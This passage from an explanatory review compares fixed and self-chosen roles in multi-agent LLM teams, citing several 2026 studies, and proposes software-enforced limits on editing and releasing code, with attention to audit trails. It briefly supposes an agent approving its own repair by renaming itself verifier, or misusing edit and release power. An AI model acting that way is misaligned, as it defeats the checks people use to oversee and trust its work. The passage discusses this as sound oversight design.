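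The enforced teams that Yang and colleagues tested come closer. When unfinished runs are counted as failures, the effect of enforcement does not differ significantly between the three models. Leaving those runs out makes enforcement appear to help weaker models more, as Canedo describes, but it also inflates the results of Llama 3.3, the weakest model, the most.

Weak models may need structure the most but be the least able to follow it. In *Architectural Design, Not Only Model Intelligence, Governs Multi-Agent LLM Performance*, Orogat, Rostam and Mansour (2026) tested planning formats on ten models because the effect depends on a model's capability. Accuracy ranged from 15.7 points higher to 32.3 points lower than with no plan, and the large losses came from formatting failures rather than bad reasoning.

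There is very little evidence beyond Claude's 3.5 percent figure for the second half of the claim, that fixed roles hinder strong models. Claude Sonnet 4.6 is also no longer close to the strongest model available. Newer models might organise themselves much better, but they might also lose less from working within a fixed role. The effect of roles also depends on the task. TeamBench's teams gained only on tasks where the single agent had struggled, and Kim, Gu and colleagues found that the same structure could greatly improve performance on financial research and seriously harm it on crafting puzzles.

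### Changing roles without changing everything else

Experiments on team design often change roles by accident. *Rethinking the Evaluation of Efficiency Methods for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes a common programming pattern in which software assigns roles from a list in the order it creates the agents. Suppose the list is planner, executor, verifier, and a researcher removes the first agent to test whether the team needs a planner. The remaining two agents become the planner and executor, so the team loses its verifier instead. Researchers can avoid this by tying each role to a fixed position before the experiment starts.

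Chen, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Toward an Organizational Science of Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, built software that lets researchers change a team's roles independently of its procedure for combining answers. In tests with ten maths problems per combination of roles and procedure, the best procedure seemed to depend on the team. One team scored 0.50 with voting and 0.90 with debate, while another scored 0.70 with both. But single runs of teams that were identical in every way that could affect the result still differed by about 0.17, so many of the differences could be noise.

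In a second experiment, Chen and colleagues moved the label "accountable" from the team's chair to its critic. This made almost no difference to voting or debate, which ignore the label. In another procedure, the accountable agent writes the final answer. Moving the label raised that procedure's score on questions that combine several facts from 0.34 to 0.42, with a gain in all three repeats. The label mattered because the chair and the critic ran on different models, so moving it changed which model wrote the answer. A label seems to have little effect unless a decision depends on it. Which agent was the better one to hold accountable also varied with the models and the task.

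None of the procedures beat the strongest single model on any of the five benchmarks. That model answered alone, without a team's budget, so the teams would probably not have beaten it at equal budgets either.

### Systems that choose or rewrite roles

If the best arrangement varies with the model and the task, software could try to choose it each time. Chen and colleagues tested a router that picks a procedure for each task to maximise

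reward = quality − 0.3 × relative cost

Debate uses the most resources of any procedure, and voting uses a third as much. This takes 0.3 off debate's score and 0.1 off voting's, so the router should choose debate over voting only if debate's predicted quality is at least 0.2 higher. In a simulation, the router scored 0.708 on average, compared with 0.669 for the best fixed choice and 0.754 for a perfect chooser. In a trial on 18 real questions, it mostly settled on one procedure that used few resources.

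Three other systems change either the roles or the models that fill them. *Dynamic Role Assignment for Multi-Agent Debate* (Zhang, Kim and colleagues, 2026) keeps the roles fixed but chooses which model fills each one. *MetaGen* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) writes new roles for each question and revises them during the run. *Roles with Rails* (Ge and Guo, 2026) lets software add and remove roles during a training phase.

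| System | Compared with | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing a model for each role (Zhang and colleagues) | The best single model in every role | 4.9 and 7.4, in two kinds of debate |
| Writing roles for each question (Wang and colleagues) | The best other method on each of five benchmarks | 0, 0.1, 0.9, 5.1 and 9.4 |
| Adding and removing roles in training (Ge and Guo) | The same starting roles, frozen | 0.5, 1.5 and 9.4, with three models |

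In Zhang and colleagues' system, every model first attempts every role on the question, and all the models score the attempts. One candidate for opponent agreed with the argument it was supposed to attack, so a reviewer gave it a low score. The method also beat the best of three random mixtures of models, by 3.6 and 6.0 points, so the gains don't come only from using a variety of models. But three models and three roles require nine attempts and 27 scores before the debate begins. The models, which include Claude 3.5, are also old.

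Wang and colleagues' system starts with a short fixed chain of roles, such as a dispatcher, a programmer and an evaluator for programming tasks. An "architect" agent proposes extra roles, and software rejects any that lack required fields, contain banned words or closely resemble existing roles. If a role's messages prove unhelpful, the architect can rewrite that role's prompt. The software can switch off or replace a link between roles as long as a path to the final judge remains. The gains were negligible on two benchmarks where earlier methods already scored above 93 percent. The largest gain was measured against a single model given a few worked examples, because some of the best competing systems had no result on that benchmark.

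Ge and Guo's gain of 9.4 points overstates what new roles contribute. The frozen team averaged 53.0 on maths and physics problems over three widely varying runs, but it scored 64.4 on them in a later comparison that seems to have used the same model. Using the later score would cut the overall gain to about 6.5 points. In the same comparison, the full system scored only 0.3 to 1.5 points lower when its roles could not change. Most of the improvement therefore came from selecting and ordering agents using estimates of how useful each had been.

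Changing roles at random did about as well as keeping them fixed on three of the four measures, but scored 13.6 points lower on the maths and physics problems. New roles can evidently hurt performance unless something checks whether they help.

### Fixed limits with a free choice of function

All the systems that worked well kept part of the team fixed. Sequential fixes the speaking order, and Wang and colleagues always keep the short chain. Ge and Guo accept a new set of roles only if it improves the score and meets five conditions: the team still covers every necessary skill, its messages remain compatible, a checker is available if the design calls for one, one protected role gives the final answer, and that answer has the right format.

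This suggests a middle design, in which software fixes the order of work and the limits on each agent, and the agents choose what to do within them. For the invoicing team, the software could enforce four rules:

- Agents take turns, and each reads the finished work of those before it.
- Only the agent whose turn it is can edit the code.
- An agent that has edited the code can't release it.
- A release requires a passing test and approval from an agent that has read the customer's complaint.

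One agent could then trace the bug, write a new test or translate an invoice, depending on what the job still needed. If the usual editor went offline, another agent could take over the repair, and a different one would handle the release. The third rule depends on what an agent has done, so it works whatever the agent calls itself. If permissions followed self-chosen titles instead, an agent could release its own repair by calling itself the verifier.

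Dochkina proposes a similar division of authority. People alone would set the system's mission, its values and the agents' right to sit out. The system could propose changes to its standards and audits, but people would have to approve them. It would control details such as batch sizes on its own. Neither this proposal nor the combination of enforced permissions with free roles has been tested. The Sequential experiments evaluated written solutions and didn't test whether agents would misuse the power to edit or release anything.

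The middle design has drawbacks even if the limits hold. Sixteen agents working in turn take much longer than sixteen working at once, although Dochkina suggests letting small groups work in parallel. With a fixed order, a false claim by the first agent can also influence both the role each later agent chooses and the work it does. When agents may sit out, each may leave a rarely chosen job to another, so the software has to reserve a place for any check that must always happen.

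### What free roles do to the audit trail

The more serious drawback is that the work may be harder to audit. In Dochkina's experiments, teams of eight agents invented 5,006 different role names. Sixteen agents running Claude invented 115 names across ten tasks. Teams of 64 used 54 percent of their names only once.

With fixed roles, an auditor can track how often the verifier approves bad work from month to month. TeamBench could calculate a false-accept rate because "verifier" meant the same thing in every run. If an agent is a "date consistency analyst" today and a "billing logic reviewer" tomorrow, most roles will have too few cases to measure. It is also harder to tell whether anyone was responsible for a check that didn't happen.

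Wang and colleagues' system logs each new role, the agents taking part, every change to the structure and the feedback that prompted it. This log helps a person reconstruct a single run, but it doesn't make thousands of runs easy to compare. Logs can also be wrong. *Understanding Issues, Causes and Solutions in Open-Source LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) counts 36 role-related problems reported by developers. In six, the software logged the wrong role for a message even when the run was correct. In the other 30, the software failed to assign roles properly, which could stop the team from starting work.

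In the middle design, an auditor could rely on what the software enforces, such as which agent edited a file, which one released it and what each had read beforehand. Those facts can be compared across runs. The auditor could tell from them that a second agent had approved the invoicing repair, but not whether that agent had set out to check the dates or had spent its turn on the translation.
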